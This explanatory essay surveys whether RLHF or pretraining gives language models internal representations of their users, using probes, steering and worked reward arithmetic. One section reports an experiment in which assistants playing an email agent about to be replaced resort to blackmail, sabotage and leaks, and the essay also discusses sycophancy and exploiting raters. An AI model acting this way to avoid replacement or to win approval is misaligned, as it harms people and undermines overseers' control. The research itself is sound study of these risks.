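# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a language model's internal representation of its user

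## How chat models are trained, and what representing a user means

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude adapt their answers to who the user seems to be. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model answers with the rate for the euro, although the user never gave a nationality. Suppose the same model also answers "Paris" to a question about "the capital", and gives the answers for Japan if the user mentions the Shibuya Crossing instead. Then something in its computation functions as the assumption that the first user is French. That assumption may well be wrong, since many tourists also mention the Eiffel Tower.

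Companies train chat models in stages. In one of the later stages, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the model to produce replies that people judge to be good. A person who wants approval has a reason to work out who is listening, but whether training on approval has a similar effect on a model is unsettled. RLHF might create the model's representation of its user, alter one that earlier training produced, or leave it unchanged and affect only how the model acts on it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing what each training stage optimises and what could count as a representation inside a neural network.

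### From continuing text to answering it

The first stage is pretraining. The model processes text from the web, books and code as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

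Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert shows this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base generates "George W. Bush" and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, produces a statement that Bush was president, with the dates of his two terms, and stops. The fact about Bush was available before the assistant training, and information about users may or may not have been.

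Everything after pretraining is post-training, and it begins with a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant. Model families use different tokens for the same structure. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on his textbook, the RLHF Book, shows examples from the open models Zephyr and Tülu, which each have one marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. A base model processes text by any number of writers and has no reserved place for "the user". The template creates one place for the user and another for the assistant.

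Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example replies. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^\star$ the example reply, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each token of the reply, given everything before it. This is the pretraining rule with one change, which is that the sum runs over the reply only. Practitioners call the change prompt masking, and the publisher Manning, in its summary of a chapter on the method, gives its purpose as teaching the model responses rather than queries. In pretraining, working out who wrote a passage helps to predict that writer's next words. Under prompt masking the user's words drop out of the loss, and information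 about the user lowers it only by helping to predict what the assistant should write.

### Human preferences as a training signal

People can often tell which of two replies is better without being able to write down a rule for it. Lambert gives the example of two replies to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. In one, the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing", while in the other, people built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. A rater who prefers the second reply is judging it by how well it suits a six-year-old.

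A reward model learns to predict such choices. It gives each pair of prompt and reply a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, and the Bradley–Terry model of preference turns a difference in scores into the probability that the winning reply $y_w$ beats the losing reply $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters made come out as probable. (Lambert notes that much of this "human" feedback now comes from other AI models.)

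In the RLHF stage itself, the model writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each reply as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm moves the parameters towards replies that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

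The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the replies that the model $\pi$ writes to prompts from the dataset $D$. The second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model at the start of this stage, which is normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much higher the log-probability of a reply is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over replies written by $\pi$. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to replies that are unlikely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

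The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. When $\beta$ is high, the model barely changes, but when it is low, training pushes the model toward higher scores with little restraint. The score is only a learned estimate of human approval, so the results can be absurd. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematics that is easy to follow but arrives at badly wrong answers.

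The objective contains no term for the user and no term for anything inside the network. Both of its terms depend only on which replies the model gives to which prompts. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal RLHF reweights the replies that the starting model could already give according to their scores. If the score depends on who is asking, as with the six-year-old, the weights will too, so a model that responds to cues about its user will do better than one that ignores them. But the formula doesn't determine how the network comes to respond to those cues. It could build a new representation of the user, sharpen an old one, or connect an old one more strongly to the reply. Any of the three could produce the same text,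 so answering the question requires measurements inside the model.

The classic recipe also has no live user. Lambert points out that RLHF, unlike classical reinforcement learning, has no state transitions: the model replies to a prompt from a dataset, the reply gets a score, and the episode ends without a user reacting. This no longer holds for some newer recipes, which train over several turns.

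Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective and does away with both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Solving the equation for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and what remains is a loss that can train the model directly on pairs of replies:

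$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$s_\theta(y)$ measures how much more probable the reply $y$ is under the model being trained than under the starting model, and training increases it for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches 80 per cent or more of the final performance at far lower cost, and it was the dominant method among open models in 2024. A model trained with DPO learns from a fixed set of reply pairs, whereas a model in RLHF learns from replies it has just written.

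Few current models went through only SFT and RLHF. Lambert describes recipes that add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and training in tool use. Models may also undergo character training, which Lambert defines in *Crafting Model Character and Products* as the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality and manner. Any of these might cause a difference between a base model and its chat version, so such a difference cannot simply be attributed to RLHF.

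### Reading activations and changing them

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy example around an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten propositions written by a single author, whose type is not stated. Andreas trained a small network, an LSTM, on 10,000 such articles to predict the next item. Its activations at each step are a list of 512 numbers.

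A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label from the total. Andreas trained one on the network's activations at the fifth token of each article. It correctly classified the author type for 98 per cent of new articles, although the network had never received author labels.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations to see whether behaviour changes. In Lambert's notation the change is

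$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at some layer, $\mathbf{v}$ the chosen vector and $\alpha$ its strength. To steer for sycophancy, for instance, researchers have a model write one set of flattering replies and one set of replies without flattery, average the activations over each set, and use the difference as $\mathbf{v}$. Adding it makes later replies more flattering, and subtracting it makes them less so. Andreas intervened more crudely. He replaced the network's starting state with the average state from type-A articles, and it then produced A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. His network had no post-training of any kind, so next-token prediction can be enough, at least in a toy world, for a representation of the author that a probe can read and an experimenter can use to control the output.

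The probe alone would have supported a weaker conclusion. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. The network computes its activations from the text, so whatever the wording gives away is likely to be still readable there. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites the underlying theorem, the data-processing inequality, under which activations cannot contain more information about a property than the text they were computed from. A high score may therefore reflect a text whose wording makes the property easy to infer. A wording baseline, which is a classifier given only the words, can check for this.

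A model's activations can also contain information that does not drive the behaviour under study. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example, though it concerns prompts rather than users. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, trained to identify the prompts that triggered an unusual kind of response, peaked at a balanced accuracy of 0.87. An identical probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model that never gave such responses, still reached 0.72, because those prompts were more ambiguous and the small model's activations encoded the ambiguity.

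### What would count as a user model

A user model is information in a model's activations about its user that also affects its replies. Choi and colleagues test for one in two ways. A representation should agree with the assumptions about the user reflected in the model's replies (its revealed beliefs), and editing the representation should change the replies to match. A user model can be wrong about the person, as when a model treats a Canadian tourist as French. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests does not identify a single "true" representation, and they doubt that a well-defined one must exist. They used post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, so their experiments cannot show at which stage of training the user model formed.

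The counterpart is a self-model, meaning information in a model's activations about itself, or about the assistant it plays, that also affects its replies. Lambert describes one candidate, the Assistant Axis, from work by Lu and colleagues on three open-weight models. They recorded activations while each model played about 275 characters. The activations varied most along an axis with bards and tricksters at one end and analysts, researchers and the default assistant at the other. In long conversations with a simulated user in distress, the activations moved away from the assistant's end and the replies became harmful. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations within a safe range, the models gave far fewer harmful replies. The shift began with the user's state and changed the assistant's character, which raises the question of how separately a network represents the two.

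The question about RLHF thus breaks into four, and a result on one of them often passes for a result on another:

1. Presence. Do the activations contain information about the user, beyond what a wording baseline recovers?
2. Separation. Does the model keep that information apart from information about the assistant? A representation of "someone in this conversation is upset" would pass a probe for the user's mood and still fail here.
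3. Use. Does the information affect the replies? Steering can test this, and a probe cannot.
4. Change. Did RLHF alter any of the above? This takes measurements before and after the RLHF stage, and a comparison of a base model with a finished assistant is not enough.

Researchers lean towards one of three views. The first is that training for approval itself teaches a model to represent its user. Choi and colleagues write that RLHF "naturally leads" models to form user models, and Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, argues that RLHF together with training against hostile prompts makes the user both a source of reward and a possible threat. The second is that models learn to represent users in pretraining, because predicting a text well means inferring who wrote it. Andreas argues this, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, similarly holds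 that pretraining produces a model able to simulate many different people and characters. The third is doubt about the evidence. Garg found that the words of a set of test conversations predicted the user's age with 98 per cent accuracy, the same accuracy that the best published probe on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a post-trained model, had achieved from its activations.

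## The view that human approval teaches a model to represent its user

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, argue that training on human approval should lead models to form user models, because a model that infers who its user is can tailor its replies and score better. They leave implicit that people differ in which replies they rate highly. They give this argument as a reason to look for user models, in the introduction to their work on decoders that extract them, and none of their experiments tests it. They add that an accurate user model can raise the score either by serving the user better or by exploiting what the judge fails to notice. Their rule of thumb for telling the two apart is whether a fully informed user would endorse the tailoring.

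### What a guess about the user is worth

To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose that half the people who ask a chat model about a slow laptop are experts and half are beginners. Reply X is a terse list of commands, and reply Y explains everything from the start. Experts approve of X with probability 0.9 and of Y with probability 0.3. Beginners approve of X with probability 0.3 and of Y with probability 0.9.

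A model that gives everyone the same reply earns an average approval of 0.6, whichever reply it is. If the model always identifies the kind of user correctly, it earns 0.9. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, it earns

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

In general, guessing with accuracy $q$ earns an average reward of $0.3 + 0.6q$. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.006, however accurate the guesses already are. Better guessing raises the reward only because experts and beginners prefer different replies. If both preferred X, a model could give X to everyone without losing any reward.

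This arithmetic holds whether or not the approval is deserved. If Y were a confident answer with a bug in it, and beginners approved of it because they couldn't check it, identifying the beginners would increase approval by the same amount.

### The policy that approval training aims at

Because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of RLHF is less extreme than "always give the best guess". For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

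$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The best policy is the earlier $\pi^*$, proportional to the starting policy times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give a short proof. Putting $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves

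$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

With only two replies, $Z$ drops out of the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(X\mid x)}{\pi^*(Y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(X\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y\mid x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,X)-r(x,Y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

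In this example, the reward is approval, $\beta = 0.3$, and the starting model gives X and Y equally often. The reward for a reply is then its average approval among the people who might have written the prompt. If a phrase in the prompt makes the user 80 per cent likely to be an expert, X averages 0.78 and Y averages 0.42. Dividing the difference of 0.36 by 0.3 gives 1.2, so the odds in favour of X are $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3 to 1.

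| What the prompt reveals | Average approval of X | Average approval of Y | How often the ideal policy gives X | Approval it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80% likely to be an expert | 0.78 | 0.42 | 77% | 0.70 |
| Certainly an expert | 0.90 | 0.30 | 88% | 0.83 |

Even a user who is certainly an expert gets the beginner's reply 12 per cent of the time, because the penalty keeps the policy near its starting odds. With $\beta = 3$ the figure for X would be only 55 per cent. With no penalty, every user who was probably an expert would get X, however slight the cue. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this general failure as distribution collapse, in which the model puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward.

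They also interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. That evidence is about which replies are good. Inferring who is asking is a separate step, and its result is already included in the figures 0.78 and 0.42, which the formula takes as given.

Actual training only approximates this ideal. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the best policy exactly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds, citing experiments by Gao and colleagues, that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. The percentages in the table therefore indicate the direction of change, but a real model is unlikely to match them.

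### Whose approval the model learns to win

The laptop example assumed that the person who approves a reply is also the person who asked for it, but these were different people in the best-known early use of RLHF on a general assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3, first with SFT and then with RLHF. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, and about 40 contractors judged the replies, ranking four to nine for each prompt. OpenAI asked the contractors to infer what the prompt's writer wanted, but they could not see where the reply would be used. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that contractors might misread what the user meant. The researchers also filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts, which removed some cues about who was asking.

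How much the model gains from guessing who the user is depends on how the contractors judge. Suppose they go by their own taste, and 80 per cent of them have the taste of an expert. X then averages 0.78 and Y 0.42 on every laptop question, whoever wrote it. The ideal policy gives X 77 per cent of the time to experts and beginners alike, so a cue about the user doesn't help. The model has adapted to an audience, but that audience is the same for every prompt, so the model doesn't need to infer anything about it from the prompt. InstructGPT may be a real example. It tended to hedge on simple questions, and its developers suspected that this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility.

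Contractors who follow OpenAI's instruction to take the user's side create a different incentive, because their scores depend on how they imagine the user from the text. If they assume that anyone who misspells "processor" is a beginner, the model scores higher by treating people who misspell it as beginners, even if half of them are experts typing in a hurry. RLHF of this kind could reward a representation of the user, but one that fits the contractors' assumptions about users.

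Pooling the ratings weakens the incentive further. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which developers combine the judgments of people who rated the same reply, then fit a single reward model to all the data. If one rater with an expert's taste and one with a beginner's both judge the same laptop question, their ratings average 0.6 for either reply. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, which left a good deal of disagreement to average out. Most of this also applies to DPO, which trains on the same kind of preference data.

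The rater can also be the user. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held the conversations themselves and chose between two replies at each turn. They were still doing a job, and when they were red-teaming, or trying to draw harmful output from the model, their task was to pick the more harmful reply. Feedback from ordinary users is closer to the laptop example. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people gave to replies from Meta's chatbot, with up to ten turns of the conversation as input. Because a heart or a thumbs-up comes from the person who asked, a reward model can predict it better by taking into account who that person is.

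The argument from approval is thus much stronger for training on users' own reactions than for the method originally called RLHF, which relied on contractors. Choi and colleagues' phrase "human annotators/users" combines two groups whose approval rewards different things.

### A user who both rewards and threatens

Hryszko starts from the same incentive and adds a second. In his account, RLHF makes the user (or the evaluator who stands in for the user) the source of reward, and training against red-team prompts makes the user a possible source of danger as well. These prompts aim to draw out harmful content but often look innocent, so a model that learns to refuse them will also refuse some harmless requests that resemble them. He cites an Anthropic collection of nearly 39,000 such attacks.

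He compares the result to disorganised attachment, a pattern psychologists describe in children whose caregiver is a source of both comfort and fear, and who switch between approaching the caregiver and watching for danger. On this account, sycophancy is appeasement, and coercion is the remaining option when appeasement cannot remove a threat. He presents the attachment comparison as an analogy between patterns of behaviour and does not claim that language models have feelings. The "Hofstadter–Möbius loop" of his title is Arthur C. Clarke's fictional diagnosis of the computer HAL, which broke down under contradictory orders.

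The laptop arithmetic covers part of this. If X means complying, Y means refusing, and honest and hostile users replace experts and beginners, a model gets more reward when it can tell hostile users from honest ones. That favors representing how dangerous the user seems. It does not by itself favor a divided picture of the user, because rewards for trust and for suspicion mostly attach to different prompts, and a policy that complies with honest requests and refuses hostile ones gets both. The two rewards conflict only when the model cannot tell whether a request is honest or hostile. Refusals of harmless requests show that such prompts exist, but a model could handle them with a single uncertain estimate of risk.

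Hryszko predicts that a linear probe will separate hostile from honest users, that its output will track whether the model complies or resists, and that the representation it detects will be distinct from the Assistant Axis, which concerns the assistant's own character. He reports that no published work had looked for this and concedes that nobody has directly observed the user model he proposes.

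Hryszko's experiment instead tested the behaviour of four finished assistants. Each model played Alex, an AI system that managed a company's email and had the stated goal of promoting the long-term interests of the United States. The emails revealed that the chief executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace Alex. Hryszko varied one paragraph of the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The neutral version gave facts about offices and staff numbers. In the trusting version, colleagues had worked with Alex for 18 months and valued its judgment. In the distrustful version, employees doubted AI systems, and a coming review would decide whether Alex kept its role. He ran 200 trials for each combination of model and paragraph, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the actions. Blackmail, sabotage, leaks and manipulation counted as coercive.

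| Model | Neutral | Trusting | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini produced far fewer coercive outputs under the trusting paragraph, and the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the distrustful paragraph, which was predicted to raise the rate, Gemini's rate was slightly lower than under the neutral one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other models were coercive too rarely for the comparison to reveal much.

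A further 600 trials, which brought the total to 3,000, used only Gemini. When the model had a private scratchpad to reason in before acting, the trusting paragraph cut coercion from 42 to 20 per cent. Without the scratchpad, coercion fell from 42.4 to 35 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The scratchpads also changed in models that rarely acted coercively. In Claude Opus 4, the share of scratchpads that mentioned leverage or bargaining fell from 80 to 40 per cent.

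A few sentences about a relationship can therefore change what a model does, at least in one model with plenty of room to improve. This does not show that human approval taught the model to represent its user. Hryszko measured text, not activations, and he notes that a scratchpad does not directly show a model's internal representations. He also did not compare the models with versions from before RLHF or before adversarial training. Even a base model might write less blackmail into a story about a trusted colleague, because such stories tend to contain less of it.

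The paragraphs used in the manipulation describe Alex's colleagues and employer, and it is far from obvious that the models processed these people as "the user". The trusting paragraph also states that Alex is not being tested, so that statement, rather than the trust, may explain part of the fall in coercion.

### From an incentive to an origin

Even if approval training rewards a model for having information about its user, the training may not have created that information. In the formula for the ideal policy, the effect of the reward multiplies the starting model's odds. Suppose the SFT model already gives X to probable experts 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4 to 1). RLHF with the 80 per cent cue multiplies those odds by 3.3, so the finished model gives X about 93 per cent of the time. Someone who examined only the finished model would find strong tailoring, but could not tell that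 more than half of it (on a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add) was there before RLHF began.

Even if a starting model splits its replies evenly, its activations may already distinguish experts from beginners without affecting which reply it gives. RLHF would then only have to connect that distinction to the reply.

A model could also win approval without a general representation of its user. It could learn to answer command-line jargon with terse commands, along with a thousand similar associations, without any shared representation of expertise. There is a decent argument that a network handling many topics would develop a shared representation anyway, because it needs fewer links. With 50 cues and 100 topics, the model would need 5,000 separate associations, while a shared representation would need only 150 links, 50 from the cues and 100 to the replies. The argument applies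 equally to pretraining, where the same cues help to predict text on every topic.

The reward model makes it even less likely that a language model first learns to represent its user during RLHF. To score the same reply differently for an expert and a beginner, the reward model has to infer from the text which of them is asking. OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model from a language model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, replacing the final layer with one that outputs a score and then training it on rankings for 33,000 prompts. It could have learned to recognise experts from those rankings alone, but it seems more likely that much of the ability came from the starting model. The compute figures also suggest an earlier origin. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that RLHF on the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days,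 less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures are a reason for doubt but don't settle the question, because a small amount of training can still teach a new distinction and the ratio describes a model from 2022.

Defenders of the view can reasonably make a narrower claim. Even if RLHF does not teach a model to recognise experts, it could teach distinctions that matter for approval and little else, such as whether a user will check the answer or tends to reward flattery. Pretraining rewards these distinctions less, because most text on the web does not record whether a reader liked it. It still rewards them to some extent, since many answers in forum threads are followed by thanks or complaints, and predicting those replies well requires anticipating who will be satisfied.

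## The view that pretraining already supplies the user model

Nearly every text in a pretraining corpus has an author whose nationality, education and opinions affect which words come next, but the text seldom states any of them. A model that infers them from the earlier words will predict the later ones better. On this view, a base model can already infer what kind of person wrote a message, and post-training only puts that ability to use.

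### How guessing the author helps to predict the next word

Suppose that a corpus has two kinds of author, British and American, in equal numbers. The probability of the next word $w$ after a text $x$ is

$$P(w\mid x)=\sum_{a}P(a\mid x)\,P(w\mid x,a)$$

where $a$ runs over the kinds of author. The first factor is the probability that this kind of author wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that such an author would write $w$ next.

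To put invented numbers in, say that 90 per cent of the British authors write "colour" and 5 per cent of the Americans do. By Bayes' rule, the author of a text that contains "colour" is British with probability

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.05}\approx0.95$$

Later the text reaches "the leaves turn red in". British authors write "autumn" next with probability 0.8, and Americans, who mostly prefer "fall", do so with probability 0.02. Without the clue from the spelling, the best estimate of the probability of "autumn" is the average, 0.41. With the clue, it rises to $0.95\times0.8+0.05\times0.02$, or about 0.76. Counting only whether the word is "autumn", this lowers the pretraining loss at that point by about 0.36 bits on average. The same inference also helps predict "lorry", "queue" and the format of dates.

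A network could produce the formula's 0.76 without representing nationality, through a direct link from "colour" to "autumn". The earlier counting argument gives a reason to expect that it does represent nationality, since a shared representation needs fewer links than thousands of separate associations, but only an experiment on a trained network can confirm this.

Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence what the models write. He imagines a text that begins with the claim that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with that belief would believe, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data.

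His toy encyclopedia supported both claims, and so does an older experiment he describes that used real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. The activation of a single neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. When the researchers fixed that neuron at its highest or lowest value, the network generated reviews with the corresponding sentiment. The network had no post-training, and what it learned about reviewers would pass both tests for a user model if reviewers were users.

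Other parts of Andreas's case are weaker evidence about pretraining. He opens with short stories in which a model attributes different beliefs to a physicist and a layperson, but the model was text-davinci-002, which he credits to the InstructGPT paper, so it had already been through post-training. He also warns that the experiments he surveys reveal only "narrow slices" of beliefs and goals.

### Authors and addressees

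In a chat, the user is the author of one turn and the addressee of the next. The reviewer and the encyclopedia writer are only authors: the network infers who is writing and then continues as the same person. An assistant has to infer one person and write as another. Let $a$ be the person who writes the reply and $b$ the person who receives it:

$$P(w\mid x)=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b\mid x)\,P(w\mid x,a,b)$$

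If people write the same reply to everyone, $P(w\mid x,a,b)$ equals $P(w\mid x,a)$ and $b$ drops out of the sum, so inferring the addressee doesn't help predict the reply.

Suppose that half the people asking questions on a computer help forum are experts and half are beginners, and that 70 per cent of replies to experts open with a command to type, against 20 per cent of replies to beginners. Without information about who wrote a question, a model should predict a 45 per cent chance that the reply opens with a command. If the wording makes the author 80 per cent likely to be an expert, the prediction rises to $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.2$, or 60 per cent. On a forum where volunteers paste the same instructions under every question, inferring the author's expertise would not change the prediction.

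In pretraining data, letters, tutoring sessions and dialogue in novels vary a good deal with the person addressed, while news stories and encyclopedia articles are written for a general audience. Inferring the addressee therefore helps a model predict some of this text, but less consistently than inferring the author does.

There is a decent argument that a model that makes the second kind of inference has little more to learn to make the first. Pretraining, unlike SFT with prompt masking, also scores the model on the words of the question. Inferring who is asking helps it predict those words, even on the forum with the pasted instructions. In the transformer networks behind current chat models, later positions can draw on the activations computed at earlier ones, so the information would be available when the reply begins. Whether the base model uses it still depends on the replies it learned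 from.

The difference also makes the model's behaviour harder to interpret. If a user writes "colour" and the model's reply contains "autumn", the model may be adapting to a British reader, or it may equally be continuing in the voice of the British writer.

### What a chat model can tell from an essay

*Language Models Model Us*, a post from the winter 2023–24 round of the AI safety training programme MATS, tested how much a model can infer about an author. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo about 300 words from essays that each person had written for the dating site OKCupid in 2012, and asked it to choose a label, such as male or female. Most experiments used 300 profiles. The baseline ignores the essay and relies only on how common each label is. The Brier score measures the error in the model's probabilities, from 0 if they are perfect to 2 if the model is always certain and always wrong.

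| Property | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (30 or under, or over) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

For age, the model beat the baseline on accuracy but had a worse Brier score because it was too confident when it was wrong. After the researchers rescaled its probabilities, its Brier score improved to 0.31 for age and 0.18 for sexuality, although its accuracy on sexuality stayed far below that of answering "straight" every time.

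The gender result held up in two checks. Excluding profiles with words that revealed the author's gender lowered accuracy only from 90 to 88 per cent. Accuracy was 80 per cent on a newer set of student essays about fixed topics, and these essays were unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

However, GPT-3.5-turbo is a chat model, so it had already been through post-training. The researchers ran no base model for comparison, so the experiment cannot show that pretraining supplied the ability. It also measured answers to a direct question about an essay's author, which leaves open whether the model infers such things when nobody asks, or uses them in its replies. The nearest thing to evidence from a base model is an anecdote in the post's introduction. A researcher known as janus found that the base version of GPT-4 could identify the blogger Gwern from a 300-word comment, with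 92 per cent confidence. Gwern's writing is widely available online, so this is weak evidence of how well the model would do with strangers.

Author inference of this kind also leads to characteristic mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examines how six frontier models misjudge authors' ages in three texts whose style runs against the stereotype for the writer's age. In ordinary data, older authors often do write more formally, so relying on style improves predictions on average but fails for a teenager who writes formally. The British and American example has the same flaw, since an American who writes "colour" would be judged 95 per cent likely to be British. A user model inherited from pretraining would likewise treat atypical users as typical.

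### Characters that exist before post-training

Researchers have better evidence from base models about the assistant's own character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, derived the axis described earlier from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in the role of each of the 275 characters. The axis is the model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average activation across the characters.

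To find out whether post-training had created this direction, they first ran the base version of Gemma on answers that the post-trained version had written in character. The activations varied along nearly the same main dimensions in both models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both models processed the same words, and any competent language model will detect differences between a bard's words and an analyst's.

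In the second test, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding the axis from the post-trained versions to their activations, then had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and a religious purpose less often. The axis therefore already had a related effect before post-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that it comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining data and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

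This direction concerns the assistant's character rather than the user, although users influence it. In simulated conversations, a numerical summary of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell along the direction. But a request for rougher, more ironic writing also moves the reply along it, and that doesn't require a representation of the person asking.

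Directions for character traits can appear very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined 17 copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who intends harm, and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. They compared the activations with those for a harmless Alex. The first usable vectors from this comparison appeared after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and vectors from early copies could still steer the finished assistant. Here too, the traits belong to the character whose words the model is producing.

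### The persona selection account

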